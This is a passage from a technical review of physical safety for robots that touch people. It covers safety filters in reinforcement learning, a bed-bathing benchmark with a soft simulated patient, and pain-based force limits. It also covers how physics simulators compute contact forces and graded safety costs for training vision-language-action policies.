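The argument for teaching the policy the limits is that otherwise it will keep choosing actions that exceed them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier reports of "chattering", in which a policy repeatedly attempts unsafe actions and the filter repeatedly overrides them.

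In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) measured how often a safety shield interrupted a robot learning to reach for a target near a simulated person. The shield, which stopped the robot before any contact, intervened in 2.5% of steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. The researchers then added a program that checked each action in advance and replaced those likely to trigger the shield. Interventions fell to about 0.25% of steps, with little or no loss of performance.

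That result shows that interruptions can be reduced, but not that a cost would reduce them. In a navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the policy prioritize avoiding the shield over doing the task. Constrained reinforcement learning, with a cost of 1 per intervention, failed to produce a good policy for the task near a person even after extensive tuning. Both methods penalized every intervention equally. Thumm and colleagues did not test a graded cost, which would also have given the policy information about how close it was to the limit.

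A policy can also be trained with the filter switched on. Oh and colleagues prove that such a policy can eventually earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails, provided the filter intervenes only when an action could make a later failure unavoidable. In their experiments with a simulated car, one filter prevented every violation, and the policy trained with it performed as well as or better than policies trained without a filter. The obstacles were fixed walls and pillars, which are much easier to predict than people. The SARA shield also overestimates the space that the robot and the person could occupy, so it intervenes more often than the proof allows.

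The proof also implies that training does not discourage the policy from proposing dangerous actions, because the reward depends on the corrected action. If the tracking system then lost track of the person, the filter could no longer correct these actions properly. Penalizing the dangerous actions that the policy proposes, before the filter corrects them, would make the policy itself somewhat safer.

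A filter also treats every contact below its limit as equally acceptable. With the standard's stiffness, the shield's blunt limit of 0.49 joules for a hand corresponds to about 270 newtons. On the Fraunhofer curve for a brief blow to the back of the hand, that force would hurt about 80% of people, while a contact with a tenth of the energy would hurt about 4%. The shield permits both contacts, so the policy needs a graded cost to prefer the gentler one. ContactRL combines a graded cost with a filter in a simple form, by training with a force penalty and then adding an energy filter.

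## A robot-bathing benchmark with a soft simulated person

ContactRL learned to touch lightly using a flat plate, which has no flesh to compress and no arm attached. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated patient with soft tissue and joints that move when pushed. They used it to compare three existing robot controllers on parts of a bed bath, a task that requires touching the person.

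### A skeleton with soft shells

The patient lies face up on a nursing bed. The skeleton consists of rigid bones linked by joints, and soft shells cover the forearm, upper arm, abdomen and nearby areas. Parts that hardly compress, such as the fingers and head, can stay rigid.

Anchors tie each shell to the bone beneath it. When the robot presses on a shell, the shell dents and the anchors pass a force on to the bone:

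$$f_c = K_c\,\phi + D_c\,\dot{\phi} .$$

Here $\phi$ is how far the shell's anchor points have moved out of place relative to the bone, $K_c$ is the stiffness of the anchors and $D_c$ is their damping. Each anchor therefore acts like a damped spring. If the force on the bone is large enough, the joint turns and the limb moves. The patient has no muscles or controller, so it never moves by itself.

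The controllers receive colour and depth images, outlines of the person and robot, and body landmarks estimated from the images. Only the scoring program has the contact forces and the patient's true joint angles. This stops a controller from using information that a real robot wouldn't have, but the score also depends on a force that controllers don't receive as input, so a robot with a force sensor might do better.

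### Matching a care manikin

The force in a slow push depends on how stiff the tissue is. If a robot presses 10 mm into the forearm, the force is 30 newtons at a stiffness of 3 newtons per millimetre and 40 newtons at 4. The benchmark's limit for the forearm is 35 newtons, so the robot would pass with the softer tissue and fail with the stiffer tissue.

He and colleagues based the simulated tissue's stiffness on a medical-care manikin, a dummy with a soft surface and movable joints. They pushed a real Franka Panda arm into the manikin's forearm and abdomen and recorded the force and the depth of the dent. They repeated the pushes in the simulator, at the same places and in the same directions, and fitted the simulated tissue to the measured curves of force against depth.

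The researchers didn't measure how the surface recovers when the robot lets go, and they make no claim about recovery or the energy that the tissue absorbs. Scrubbing repeatedly loads and unloads the skin, so the simulated forces in scrubbing tasks depend partly on behaviour that nobody has checked.

The upper arm, which accounts for 40 of the 140 runs per controller, has no measured curve and reuses the forearm's settings. He and colleagues say that the upper-arm scores can be used to compare controllers but don't validate the forces there.

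### Pain limits as a pass-or-fail gate

The benchmark has seven tasks: touching, pushing and scrubbing the forearm, touching and scrubbing the upper arm, and touching and scrubbing the abdomen. Each controller attempts every task from 20 starting positions. The scoring program records whether the attempt succeeded and calculates four physical measures:

- the peak contact force;
- the joint-limit margin, which is the smallest angle left before one of the patient's joints reaches the end of its range;
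- force stability, measured as the standard deviation of the force during contact;
- the share of the time that the robot spends moving.

Only the peak force has a pass-or-fail gate. He et al. start from the Fraunhofer pain limits for slow, blunt pressing, which are 100 newtons for the forearm and upper arm and 60 for the abdomen. They multiply these by 0.35 to get gates of 35 newtons for both arm regions and 21 for the abdomen. A run passes if it completes the task, touches the correct region and keeps the peak force within the gate.

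Discounting the published limits makes sense because they are 75th percentiles, at which most people already feel pain. But the same discount doesn't protect every body region equally. According to the curves in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, in a group that is 70% male, a contact exactly at the gate would hurt about 5% of people on the forearm, 11% on the upper arm and 17% on the abdomen. For women, the abdomen figure is about 38%.

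The published abdominal limit of 60 newtons looks slightly too high. On the study's own curve, the 75th percentile is about 53 newtons for a group that is 70% male, and it comes close to 60 only for an all-male group. The pressing device measured force in only one direction, so the study could not measure how much sideways drag on the skin, as in scrubbing, contributes to pain.

*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scales the same pain limits differently, using a survey of where 98 people, many of them with disabilities or limited mobility, would accept a robot's touch. The comfort limit for a body part is 0.7 times its pain limit, multiplied by how often people chose that part relative to the most popular one. A part chosen half as often as the most popular one therefore gets a factor of 0.35, the value that He and colleagues use everywhere. The survey adds information that pain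 thresholds leave out, since people may object to a touch that doesn't hurt. However, it didn't cover how much force people would accept, so it can't show that halving the force is the right response to halved acceptance.

### Three controllers, 140 runs each

The first controller is a state machine, a program that works through a fixed series of steps. It takes one image at the start, and scripts then compute possible contact points and approach directions. A language model picks from a set of predefined movements to match the instruction. The controller takes no more images during the movement.

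The second, VoxPoser, uses language and vision models to build a three-dimensional map of where the robot should and shouldn't go, then plans a path through it. The third, π0.5, is a VLA. He and colleagues used a public version trained on the same type of robot arm and didn't train it further for bathing.

| Controller | Success | Success within force gate | Touched correct region | Median peak force | Median force variation |
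|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | 72.9% | 56.4% | 95.0% | 19.5 N | 3.5 N |
| VoxPoser | 27.9% | 27.9% | 86.4% | 1.5 N | 0.2 N |
| π0.5 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 15.4 N | 4.4 N |

The state machine completed the task in 102 runs, but exceeded the force gate in 23 of them. A benchmark that checked only task completion would have counted those 23 runs as successes. The state machine also exceeded the gate in 13 runs in which it failed the task.

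In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in simulated kitchens without people. Depending on the policy, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule, such as a limit on contact force or on how far a held object may tilt.

π0.5 made contact in only 30 runs, always with the wrong part of the body, so the forces in its row don't describe bathing contact. Its single success was one of these, which means that the basic success check accepted a run in which the robot touched the wrong place. The same model averages 96.6% success on the tabletop tasks that Fan and colleagues tested. Its near-zero score here is evidence that such skills don't transfer to bathing without further training, but it doesn't show what the model could learn with it.

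The joint-limit margin barely differed between the controllers. In the push task, the median margin was negative for all three, meaning a joint had gone past its limit, but by less than a tenth of a degree. VoxPoser, whose pushes were often too weak to count, scored almost the same as the state machine. This may be because some joint already rests near the end of its range before the robot arrives, which would make the smallest margin a poor measure of the push.

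### How much depends on the factor of 0.35

He and colleagues call 0.35 a representative cautious value rather than a calibrated one, and they recalculated the results for factors from 0.20 to 1.00. VoxPoser stayed at 27.9% and π0.5 at zero for every factor. The table shows the state machine's results and the share of people who would feel pain from a contact exactly at the gate. That share is calculated from the Fraunhofer curves for a group that is 70% male.

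| Factor | Gate for arm / abdomen | People hurt at the gate, by region | State machine's success within gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 / 12 N | 1–4% | 35.0% |
| 0.35 | 35 / 21 N | 5–17% | 56.4% |
| 0.70 | 70 / 42 N | 44–60% | 71.4% |
| 1.00 | 100 / 60 N | 75–81% | 72.1% |

He and colleagues point out that the ranking of the controllers and the gap between plain and gated success persist at every setting. But the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to less than one at the full pain limits, where the gate removes only one successful run. The amount of excess force that the plain success rate leaves out therefore depends heavily on where the gate is set. The ranking is also less secure at the strict setting of 0.20, where the state machine passes 49 runs and VoxPoser 39, a difference that could easily be chance.

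Most of the state machine's excess forces fell between 35% and 70% of the pain limits, so they would probably be painful for some patients and not others. These results aren't evidence that the state machine would have injured anyone.

A pass-or-fail gate gives the same result for 36 newtons on the forearm as for 90. To avoid this in their own benchmark, Fan and colleagues add a severity score. It is zero up to the limit, rises in proportion to the excess until it reaches 1 at twice the limit, and stays at 1 above that. With their contact limit of 200 newtons, a force of 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 scores 0.5, and 400 and 500 both score 1.

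### Gentle but ineffective

VoxPoser applied the lowest forces, and all 39 of its successes stayed within the strictest gate. It touched the correct region in 121 runs but completed the task in only 39, mostly when the task required only a touch. In 68 of its 101 failures, the main problem was too little progress. The robot typically reached the patient but then moved too weakly to finish pushing or scrubbing.

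VoxPoser's contact also appears to be the steadiest, with a force variation of 0.2 newtons against the state machine's 3.5, but this is mostly because it presses less hard. The variation is about 14% of the median peak force for VoxPoser and 18% for the state machine. A stability cost measured in newtons would therefore mostly repeat the force cost.

He and colleagues think the map keeps steering the robot towards positions rated as safe even after contact, when the robot should be doing the task. They suggest switching to a different goal at that point, such as a set sliding distance for scrubbing. Low force isn't a fault in itself. Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, recorded trained clinicians wiping volunteers. When the clinicians used mild pressure, they still moved the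 cloth across the skin, but the forces their glove sensors measured were hardly distinguishable from noise.

A training reward would likewise have to require the wiping itself, because a policy that never touches anyone has a contact cost of zero.

### What the manikin and the passive patient leave out

A manikin can differ considerably from a person of the same weight. In *Handling Comparison between a Human and a Patient Simulator*, Kowalski, Gliesche and colleagues had a nurse turn an 80 kg rescue dummy and a person of almost the same weight in bed, five times each. A force plate under the nurse's feet recorded average forces 1.28 times as high for the dummy as for the person for turns towards the nurse, and 2.74 times as high for turns away. The study used a different kind of dummy, a different task and only one person for comparison, so its ratios can't be used to correct the bathing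 results, but they are a reason to doubt that matching a manikin means matching a patient.

The results for different gates give a rough idea of how much such errors could matter. If real forces were 1.75 times the simulated ones and nothing else changed, the state machine's 56.4% would fall to 35.0%, the value for a factor of 0.20. If real forces were half the simulated ones, it would rise to 71.4%. He and colleagues didn't systematically test how the results depend on the anchors' stiffness and damping.

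The stiffness of living tissue also changes from moment to moment. In *Soft tissue material properties based on human abdominal in vivo macro-indenter measurements*, Remus, Sure and colleagues (2024) pressed a rounded probe up to 30 mm into the abdomens of ten men. Stiffness differed significantly between tensed and relaxed muscles. A patient who tenses at a cold cloth would therefore change the force produced by the same robot movement, but neither the manikin nor the simulated patient can tense.

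Patients also move. Lakshmipathy and colleagues saw substantial movement, some of it voluntary and some in response to the washing, even though their six volunteers were healthy adults sitting on a stool. When the clinicians used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand steadying the person rather than the wiping hand. A benchmark of touching, pushing and scrubbing doesn't test that steadying grip, which may require the most force from a bathing robot.

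The calibration covers only slow pushes, and the pain limits behind the gates are also for slow pressing. If a robot arm swung into the patient, the simulator would still calculate a peak force, but the manikin tests wouldn't support that value, and the gate would be little help in judging whether the blow would hurt.

He and colleagues used their scores only to evaluate controllers, not to train policies. PrioriTouch comes closer to training with the same pain data. It learns which contacts to prioritize, with a penalty that grows with the force above a person's comfort limit, and it runs its riskier experiments in a simulated copy of the scene. In a bed-bathing test with a real robot, seven of eight volunteers preferred it to a version that reordered contacts by a fixed rule. However, it learns only the order of priority, and the robot follows a path recorded in advance.

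Fan and colleagues trained π0.5, a VLA, further on safety labels from their benchmark, using a method that teaches a model to favour the better of two examples. The share of safe runs on one set of tabletop tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. This shows that a VLA can learn from safety scores, but the labels concern furniture, objects and the robot itself, so the result doesn't show whether a VLA can learn from scores based on human pain.

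## What a simulator must model for each metric

The simulated patient built by He and colleagues has soft tissue, but many simulators that train robot policies treat the robot and the person as rigid bodies by default. These simulators can produce accurate positions, speeds and masses but badly wrong contact forces. Pagliarani and colleagues note that predicting the load from a particular robot requires a model of its mechanics, its controller and how the contact develops. Some metrics require much less modeling.

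### Requirements by metric

The table lists what the simulator, or a calculation attached to it, must include. The row on tissue damage applies if the designer uses the energy limits from the pig-tissue tests.

| Metric | Body region | Tissue stiffness and damping | Contact area and shape | Recoil or clamping | Head and neck motion | Joint elasticity and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
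| HIC | head only | yes | only through stiffness | yes | yes | little |
| Peak force, brief blow | yes | yes | only through stiffness | yes | for blows to the head | little |
| Peak force, slow pressing | yes | yes, if the controller is stiff | little | yes | no | yes |
| Pressure | yes | yes | yes | yes | for blows to the head | as for force |
| Transferred energy | yes | only for the limit | only for the limit | yes | for blows to the head | only through effective mass |
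| Tissue damage | yes, down to the finger | no | yes | yes | no | only through effective mass |
| Pain probability | yes | yes | yes | yes | for blows to the head | as for force |

To compute HIC, a simulator must let the head move separately from the trunk. A simple human model that rigidly attaches the head to a 75 kg body would make HIC far too low and contact force too high. In the earlier example of a 4 kg arm hitting a 4 kg head at 2 metres per second, the spring formula's HIC would fall from 29 to less than 0.1, because the arm would have to accelerate the whole body. The contact force would rise by 38%.

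The peak force of a brief blow depends on the tissue's stiffness, as in the spring model, but hardly on the controller, which reacted too late to affect it in the DLR tests. Elastic joints matter mainly because they lower the effective mass by decoupling the motors' inertia from the impact during the first few milliseconds.

In slow pressing, the force depends on how stiff the controller is compared with the tissue. Suppose a controller with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre has a target 20 mm beneath the skin. It presses with 200 newtons against a rigid body, but only about 46 against tissue with a stiffness of 3 newtons per millimetre, because the tissue compresses most of the way to the target. With a controller a tenth as stiff, the two forces are 20 and 15 newtons, so the tissue model matters much less.

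To calculate pressure, a simulator needs a contact area that grows as the tissue compresses, but most simulators represent a contact by one or more points. The *Computation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a simulator widely used in robot learning, lists up to four contact points for a box on a plane. This number doesn't depend on the size of the box, so a designer can't infer the contact area from it.

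Transferred energy requires the least modeling. The simulator needs only the two effective masses, their relative speed just before contact, and whether the body part can recoil. The designer needs stiffness and contact area only to set the energy limit.

Rigid-body simulators don't calculate whether skin tears, so a designer has to look up the damage by tool shape, body part and type of contact. The simulated shape can be misleading because MuJoCo, when it computes collisions, replaces a mesh that has hollows with its convex hull, the shape of a wrapping stretched tightly around it. A fork becomes a solid wedge, and a hand modelled as one mesh loses the gaps between its fingers. Designers can split such objects into several convex pieces, but they may still have to label sharp edges manually.

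To estimate pain probability, a simulator must model everything it models for force, plus the duration of the contact, because the pain curves for a blow and for slow pressing differ. It must also model the contact area, since each curve was measured with a probe of one size.

### One blow at three step lengths

The length of a simulator's time steps can change the reported force more than any property of the robot. In the earlier example, a 5 kg robot hits a free hand at 1.4 metres per second, with a combined mass of 0.54 kg. In the spring model, the force peaks at about 280 newtons after 4 milliseconds, and the contact ends after about 8 milliseconds.

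A rigid contact has no spring. The simulator finds that the bodies touch and calculates the impulse that keeps them from moving into each other. If they don't bounce, that impulse is the combined mass times the speed, or 0.75 newton-seconds. To turn it into a force, the simulator or its user divides by the step length $h$:

$$F_{\text{reported}}=\frac{\mu v}{h}.$$

The table shows the result for three common step lengths. The third column gives the share of people that force would hurt, according to the Fraunhofer curve for a brief blow to the back of the hand. The last column applies the same rigid contact to the 4 kg arm and the 4 kg head.

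| Contact model | Force on the hand | People hurt | HIC in the head example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid, step of 1/60 s | 45 N | under 1% | 1.5 |
| Rigid, step of 1/240 s | 180 N | 45% | 12 |
| Rigid, step of 1/1000 s | 750 N | over 99% | 105 |
| Tissue spring | 280 N | 81% | 29 |

The collision is the same in every row. The pain limits measured on volunteers are peak forces during a blow, which depend on how quickly the tissue brings the robot and the hand to the same speed. The rigid calculation divides the impulse by a time interval that the programmer chose for other reasons, so comparing the result with a pain limit is meaningless. If the bodies bounced perfectly, the three forces would double.

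With rigid contact, the computed force grows without limit as the time step shrinks, even though shorter steps usually make a simulation more accurate. A designer can't correct this with a fixed factor, because the error changes with mass and stiffness. Clamping the hand raises the combined mass from 0.54 kg to 5 kg, which triples the force in the spring model but multiplies it by nine in the rigid one. The rigid formula also ignores stiffness, so it gives the same force for a forehead and an abdomen of equal effective mass.

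This may affect ContactRL, whose simulator used time steps of 1/60 of a second. If its contacts were rigid, the simulator would have recorded a blow like this one as 45 newtons, within the paper's limit of 50.

Adding a tissue spring helps only if the simulator's time steps are short enough to capture the blow. With steps of 1/240 of a second, the blow to the hand spans only two steps, and the highest recorded force could be 29% below the true peak even if the simulated motion were exact. With steps of 1/1000 of a second, the error would be less than 2%. With steps of 1/60 of a second, the whole blow could fall between two steps.

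Slow pressing mostly avoids the problem. If a controller pushes steadily with 50 newtons, the impulse in each step is 50 newtons times the step length, and dividing by the step length gives 50 newtons again. A simulated force is therefore much easier to defend for a push during a bed bath than for a swinging arm.

### How four simulators soften contact

Contacts in MuJoCo are always at least slightly soft. Each contact has a virtual spring and damper, which set the acceleration that the solver aims for. By default, users control the spring and damper through a time constant $T$ and a damping ratio. The manual's section on solver parameters gives default values of 0.02 seconds for $T$ and 1 for the damping ratio.

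These defaults have nothing to do with human tissue. Under the manual's approximate formulas, the force at first touch is

$$F_0\approx\frac{2\mu v}{T},$$

which is about 75 newtons for the struck hand, roughly a quarter of the spring model's peak. The virtual damper produces this force immediately because it responds to speed. In the tissue spring, the force starts at zero and builds up as the hand compresses.

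A shorter time constant makes the contact harder, but MuJoCo normally keeps the time constant at twice the step length or more so that the simulation stays stable. At that minimum, $2\mu v/T$ becomes $\mu v/h$, and the soft contact produces the same 45, 180 and 750 newtons as the rigid one.

MuJoCo also accepts a stiffness and a damping value directly, and its manual recommends this format for fitting a model to measurements. But the stiffness acts on acceleration rather than force, so the user has to divide the tissue's stiffness by the combined mass. In MuJoCo's units, 75,000 newtons per metre becomes 140,000 for the free hand and 15,000 for the clamped hand. Using 140,000 for both would make the force on the clamped hand three times too high.

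The model also doesn't account for earlier deformation. If a robot presses into soft tissue, withdraws and presses again before the tissue has recovered, MuJoCo calculates the second push as if it had, which could matter for scrubbing.

PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, reports an impulse for each contact point. Dividing the impulse by the time step gives a force, according to NVIDIA's *PxContactPairPoint*. With rigid contact, this calculation leads to the problem in the table. Since version 5.1, users can instead choose compliant contact, which uses a spring and damper (NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*). Compliant contact works best when the contact points stay in roughly the same places from step to step, which is less likely when a detailed mesh slides over a body.

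PhysX has a version of this spring that also acts on acceleration and has a time constant. PhysX defines the time constant as the full period of the oscillation, while MuJoCo's definition leaves out a factor of $2\pi$. A time constant of 0.02 seconds with a damping ratio of 1 therefore produces a spring about 39 times as stiff in PhysX as in MuJoCo. Copying contact settings from one simulator to the other would change every impact force.

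PhysX also creates contact points before two shapes touch. With default settings in metric units, it starts when they are 4 cm apart, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*. A cost that counted these points would penalise a robot for coming near someone, so the designer has to check that the distance has reached zero or that the impulse is above zero.

PyBullet, which ContactRL used, returns a normal force for each contact point, as a sample program in Tessl's *Collision Detection* shows. Its engine, Bullet, solves for impulses, so the force from a brief rigid impact depends on the step length. The PyBullet guide lists functions for setting the step length and for changing a body's dynamics, including its contact stiffness and damping.

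Newton, a newer simulator that runs on graphics processors, can use MuJoCo's solver. It converts the user's contact stiffness and damping into MuJoCo's time constant and damping ratio. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, the solver uses MuJoCo's defaults if either value is zero. A designer who entered the standard's values for the hand, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and no damping, would therefore get the default contact and its force of 75 newtons.

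Of these four, Newton models pressure most directly. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* describes its hydroelastic contacts, which spread a continuous pressure over a patch instead of concentrating the force at points, and presents them as a tool for touch sensing and manipulation. A designer would still have to fit the pressure to measurements on a body before comparing it with a pain limit.

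These contacts also take more computing time. To save time, Newton's *Collisions* suggests searching for contacts once per frame rather than at every smaller step. A frame in its sample program lasts a sixtieth of a second, twice as long as the blow to the hand, so the shortcut suits grasping better than impacts.

### Forces from overlapping shapes

A simulator can also report a large force when nothing has collided. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid to fall with less damage to itself. The simplified shapes around neighbouring body parts overlapped slightly, although the real parts fit together. The solver applied enormous forces to separate them, which distorted the reward.

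The way solvers correct overlap explains why such forces can be so large. An answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *How are penetration forces calculated in PhysX 4 and 5*, describes a correction term proportional to the depth of the overlap divided by the step length. In PhysX 4, the factor is 0.8. Dividing the resulting impulse by the step length again gives

$$F_{\text{false}}\approx\frac{0.8\,\mu\,\delta}{h^2},$$

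where $\delta$ is the depth of the overlap. For the 0.54 kg of the hand example, an overlap of 1 mm would produce about 25 newtons at a step of 1/240 of a second and about 430 at 1/1000, even if nothing moved. PhysX tries to remove this correction before it reports the force, but according to the forum answer, some of it can remain if the solver stops after too few iterations.

Meng and colleagues excluded all contact forces between neighbouring parts from the reward. They measured stress there with the joint reaction force, the internal force that holds a joint together. They also discarded starting positions in which the robot overlapped with itself or the ground.

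By default, MuJoCo and Newton also ignore contact between bodies joined directly to each other. This is fairly safe for a cost on human injury because it removes only contacts within the robot or within the person. If a finger is caught between two robot links, the simulator still counts its contact with each link.

Discarding every force above some threshold would be more dangerous, since it would also remove the severe blows the cost is meant to prevent. A designer should also check that no training episode starts with the robot inside the person. Otherwise the policy would receive a penalty for a collision it couldn't avoid.

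The SafeFall results give only limited support for trusting the remaining forces. In simulation, the trained policy reduced the average peak contact force by 59%, from 3,138 to 1,279 newtons, compared with letting the joints go limp and damping their motion. On the real robot, Meng and colleagues used motion capture to measure the impulse over 100 milliseconds, which fell by 22%. They didn't measure peak force in the real tests, so those tests don't confirm the 59% reduction.

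### Soft tissue or a separate collision model

One remedy is to simulate the tissue. A detailed model divides the tissue into many small deformable elements and calculates how each one stretches and pushes on its neighbours. This can provide the contact area, the pressure distribution and the force over time, including during rubbing. The soft shells in He et al. are a simpler model, fitted to slow pushes on a manikin.

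The main drawback of a detailed body model is computing time. *Mechanical Models II*, part of the manual for the ArtiSynth biomechanics simulator, advises that a time step should not exceed the time a disturbance takes to cross the smallest element. Disturbances travel faster through stiffer tissue, so it needs shorter steps. Halving the element width halves the allowed step and, in three dimensions, multiplies the number of elements by eight, so the simulator does about 16 times as much computation. Reinforcement learning may need millions of steps, so training with a detailed body takes a lot of computation.

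The extra detail also requires stiffness and damping measurements for each body region at the speeds of interest. Even a perfect deformation model would need a threshold from another source to determine when skin tears or a person feels pain.

Alternatively, the training simulator can handle movement while a separate model calculates the injury. Mansfeld and Haddadin built such a model for blunt impacts in *Collision Analysis and Safety Evaluation using a Collision Model*. It takes the robot's mass, speed and surface curvature as inputs and simulates a simplified robot hitting a human model made of several connected bodies. The resulting forces, torques and deflections give an injury measure suited to the body part, such as HIC for the head or compression for the chest.

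A designer could run the collision model in advance for many combinations of inputs and store the resulting injury measures in a table. During training, the program would look up the injury measure using the body part, effective masses, contact shape and relative speed from the simulator. The speed has to come from the step before contact, because a rigid solver may already have removed it by the end of the contact step. The lookup takes almost no time, and the result hardly depends on the step length. Huck and colleagues' hazard search used a simpler form of this approach, with the standard's equations as the collision model.

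Mansfeld and Haddadin compared their calculated forehead forces with DLR's crash-test measurements. For the KUKA KR6, the 235 kg industrial arm in those tests, the calculated and measured forces were fairly close, especially at higher forces. For the lightweight arm, the calculated forces were 3.5 to 5 times the measured ones. The table shows two of the comparisons for each robot.

| Robot | Calculated force | Measured force |
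|---|---|---|
| KUKA KR6 | 2.09 kN | 1.88 kN |
| KUKA KR6 | 2.41 kN | 2.21 kN |
| DLR lightweight arm | 1.90 kN | 0.48 kN |
| DLR lightweight arm | 2.54 kN | 0.73 kN |

Mansfeld and Haddadin describe the estimates as mostly conservative, which is acceptable for a safety limit. In a training cost, such errors can reverse which of two blows counts as more harmful. The model assigns a higher force to the lightweight arm's 2.54-kilonewton blow than to either KR6 blow in the table, although the measured force was less than half as high. A policy for the lightweight arm would also learn to be more cautious than the measurements justify.

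The approach is also limited to collisions that someone has modelled in advance, so a sharp tool needs a separate table based on tissue tests. It doesn't change what happens after a collision in the training simulator. If the rigid contact there makes the hand bounce away too fast, the simulator may predict a second impact with a shelf that a real hand wouldn't hit. The approach also can't handle slow pressing, where the controller determines the force.

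For brief blows, the separate calculation is the better choice at present. It avoids the contact solver, which is the least reliable part of the simulation, and a designer can correct its errors by comparing its results with crash tests. For bathing or lifting, where contact lasts for seconds and pressure matters, simulating soft tissue is worth the extra computing time. A robot whose tasks involve both kinds of contact could use both methods, computing the cost with one or the other depending on how long the contact lasts.

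### Checking the numbers against measuring devices

Engineers already measure collision forces without involving a person. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, described a prototype that copies the stiffness of different body regions and records both brief and sustained forces (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012, in *Collaborative Robotics*). Commercial devices are similar, with a rubber pad in place of skin, a spring in place of the tissue beneath it, and a sensor that records the force. An optional pressure-sensitive film records where the load is concentrated.

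To check a simulator, an engineer would first model the device, including its pad and spring. The real robot and the simulated one would then hit it at the same speed and in the same posture. The comparison should cover the peak force, the time to the peak and the force that remains afterwards. It should be repeated at several positions, because Svarny and colleagues measured variation across the workspace.

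*IROS 2022 Experiment Description*, a report hosted by the Technical University of Munich, contains data suitable for such a check. A Panda arm hit a Pilz measuring device at four speeds up to 0.25 metres per second. The device imitated a forehead, a calf and an abdomen in turn. The researchers tested nine reflexes (programmed reactions to contact, such as stopping, yielding or pulling back) and repeated each test ten times.

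The calf setting used a spring of 60 newtons per millimetre. With the standard's effective mass of 5.5 kg for this arm, the spring formula predicts 144 newtons at the highest speed. The device measured 118 to 121 newtons, depending on the reflex. At 0.08 metres per second, the formula predicts 46 newtons, and the device measured 27 to 33. The formula therefore overestimated the force by about a fifth at the highest speed and by at least 40% at 0.08 metres per second. The calculation leaves out the rubber pad, which could explain part of the difference.

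At 0.25 metres per second on the forehead setting, the choice of reflex hardly changed the peak force, which ranged from 139 to 150 newtons. It mattered much more half a second after contact began, when a robot that simply stopped was still pressing with about 49 newtons and every other reflex averaged close to 1 newton or less. A simulator with a poor model of the controller could therefore predict the peak correctly and still miss the clamping that follows. At 0.15 metres per second on the same setting, the reflex also affected the peak, which ranged from 74 to 97 newtons.

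The robot's own force estimate was a poor substitute for the device's measurement. In the forehead tests at the highest speed, the estimate peaked at 71 to 77 newtons, about half the measured force. The robot's energy estimate could be even further off. At 0.15 metres per second, the device data gave 0.062 to 0.084 joules of exchanged energy, while the robot's data gave 0.005 to 0.038. A simulator tuned to match the robot's internal data would train the policy on impacts much milder than real ones.

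A simulator that matches real collisions on average is still inadequate if it gets the harshest ones wrong. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest predicting a lower bound for the safety margin and checking how often the actual margin falls below it. With a 5% bound, that should happen in no more than about 5 of 100 test collisions.

A device fixed to a table tests only clamped contact. For free contact, the engineer needs a target that can move away, such as the pendulum in the SARA shield tests, and a force sensor fast enough to record the peak. Neither test shows that a living hand has the same stiffness as the spring, or that the pain limit is right. If the device and the simulator both use the standard's stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, their results can match exactly and still differ from the force on a real hand.

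## Turning an injury metric into a graded cost

Even with a simulator that predicts contact forces correctly, a designer still has to decide how steeply the cost rises with force and how to combine many contacts into one total. Existing methods for training VLAs for safety are a starting point, although most count collisions instead of measuring their severity.

### What VLA training penalises now

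In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to a VLA that finds and fetches objects in simulated homes. They penalised five kinds of behaviour: colliding in tight corners, hitting obstacles that have gone out of view, damaging fragile objects near the target, knocking down precariously placed items such as a knife on a table edge, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each violation adds 1 to the cost, whatever its consequences.

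SafeVLA compares its policy with one trained by FLaRe, a method that rewards only task success. Across three tasks, SafeVLA cut the cumulative cost by 83.58%, while the average success rate rose from 78% to 81%. Collisions in corners and with unseen obstacles made up 96% of the FLaRe policy's cost, and SafeVLA cut them from 11.5 to 1.6 per run. But contacts with dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065 per run. That increase may be chance, but because every violation has a cost of 1, a real increase of that size would barely have changed the total.

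Zhang and colleagues also report that their training eliminated runs with a total cost above 10, which they treat as extreme. This total counts violations without weighting them by severity, so a robot that bumps into the same door 11 times would exceed the threshold, but one that knocks a knife onto someone's foot once would not. They acknowledge that real robots need costs weighted by severity and say that their method could use them, but they left this for later work because severity depends on context.

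Their budget would also need to change. They set it at 20% of the FLaRe policy's cost, which is a reasonable way to compare algorithms. But if that policy broke a finger in one run out of 50, this budget would allow a broken finger in one run out of 250.

*SafeDojo* (2026) describes training a VLA inside a world model, a network that generates video of what the robot's actions would lead to. A second network, trained on recordings labelled only as collision or no collision, estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, and the limit is 0.2. On obstacle layouts like those used in training, 53% of runs succeeded without a collision, compared with 45% for SafeVLA's method. On new layouts, the two methods performed almost equally.

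SafeDojo's cost takes any value between 0 and 1, but it measures the probability of contact rather than its force, which the paper lists among the risks that its labels don't capture. A light touch that is certain to happen therefore gets a higher cost than a heavy blow that is only likely. Averaging over 16 steps also lowers the cost of brief contacts. If the network predicted contact with probability 1 at one step and 0 at all the others, the cost would be 1/16, or about 0.06.

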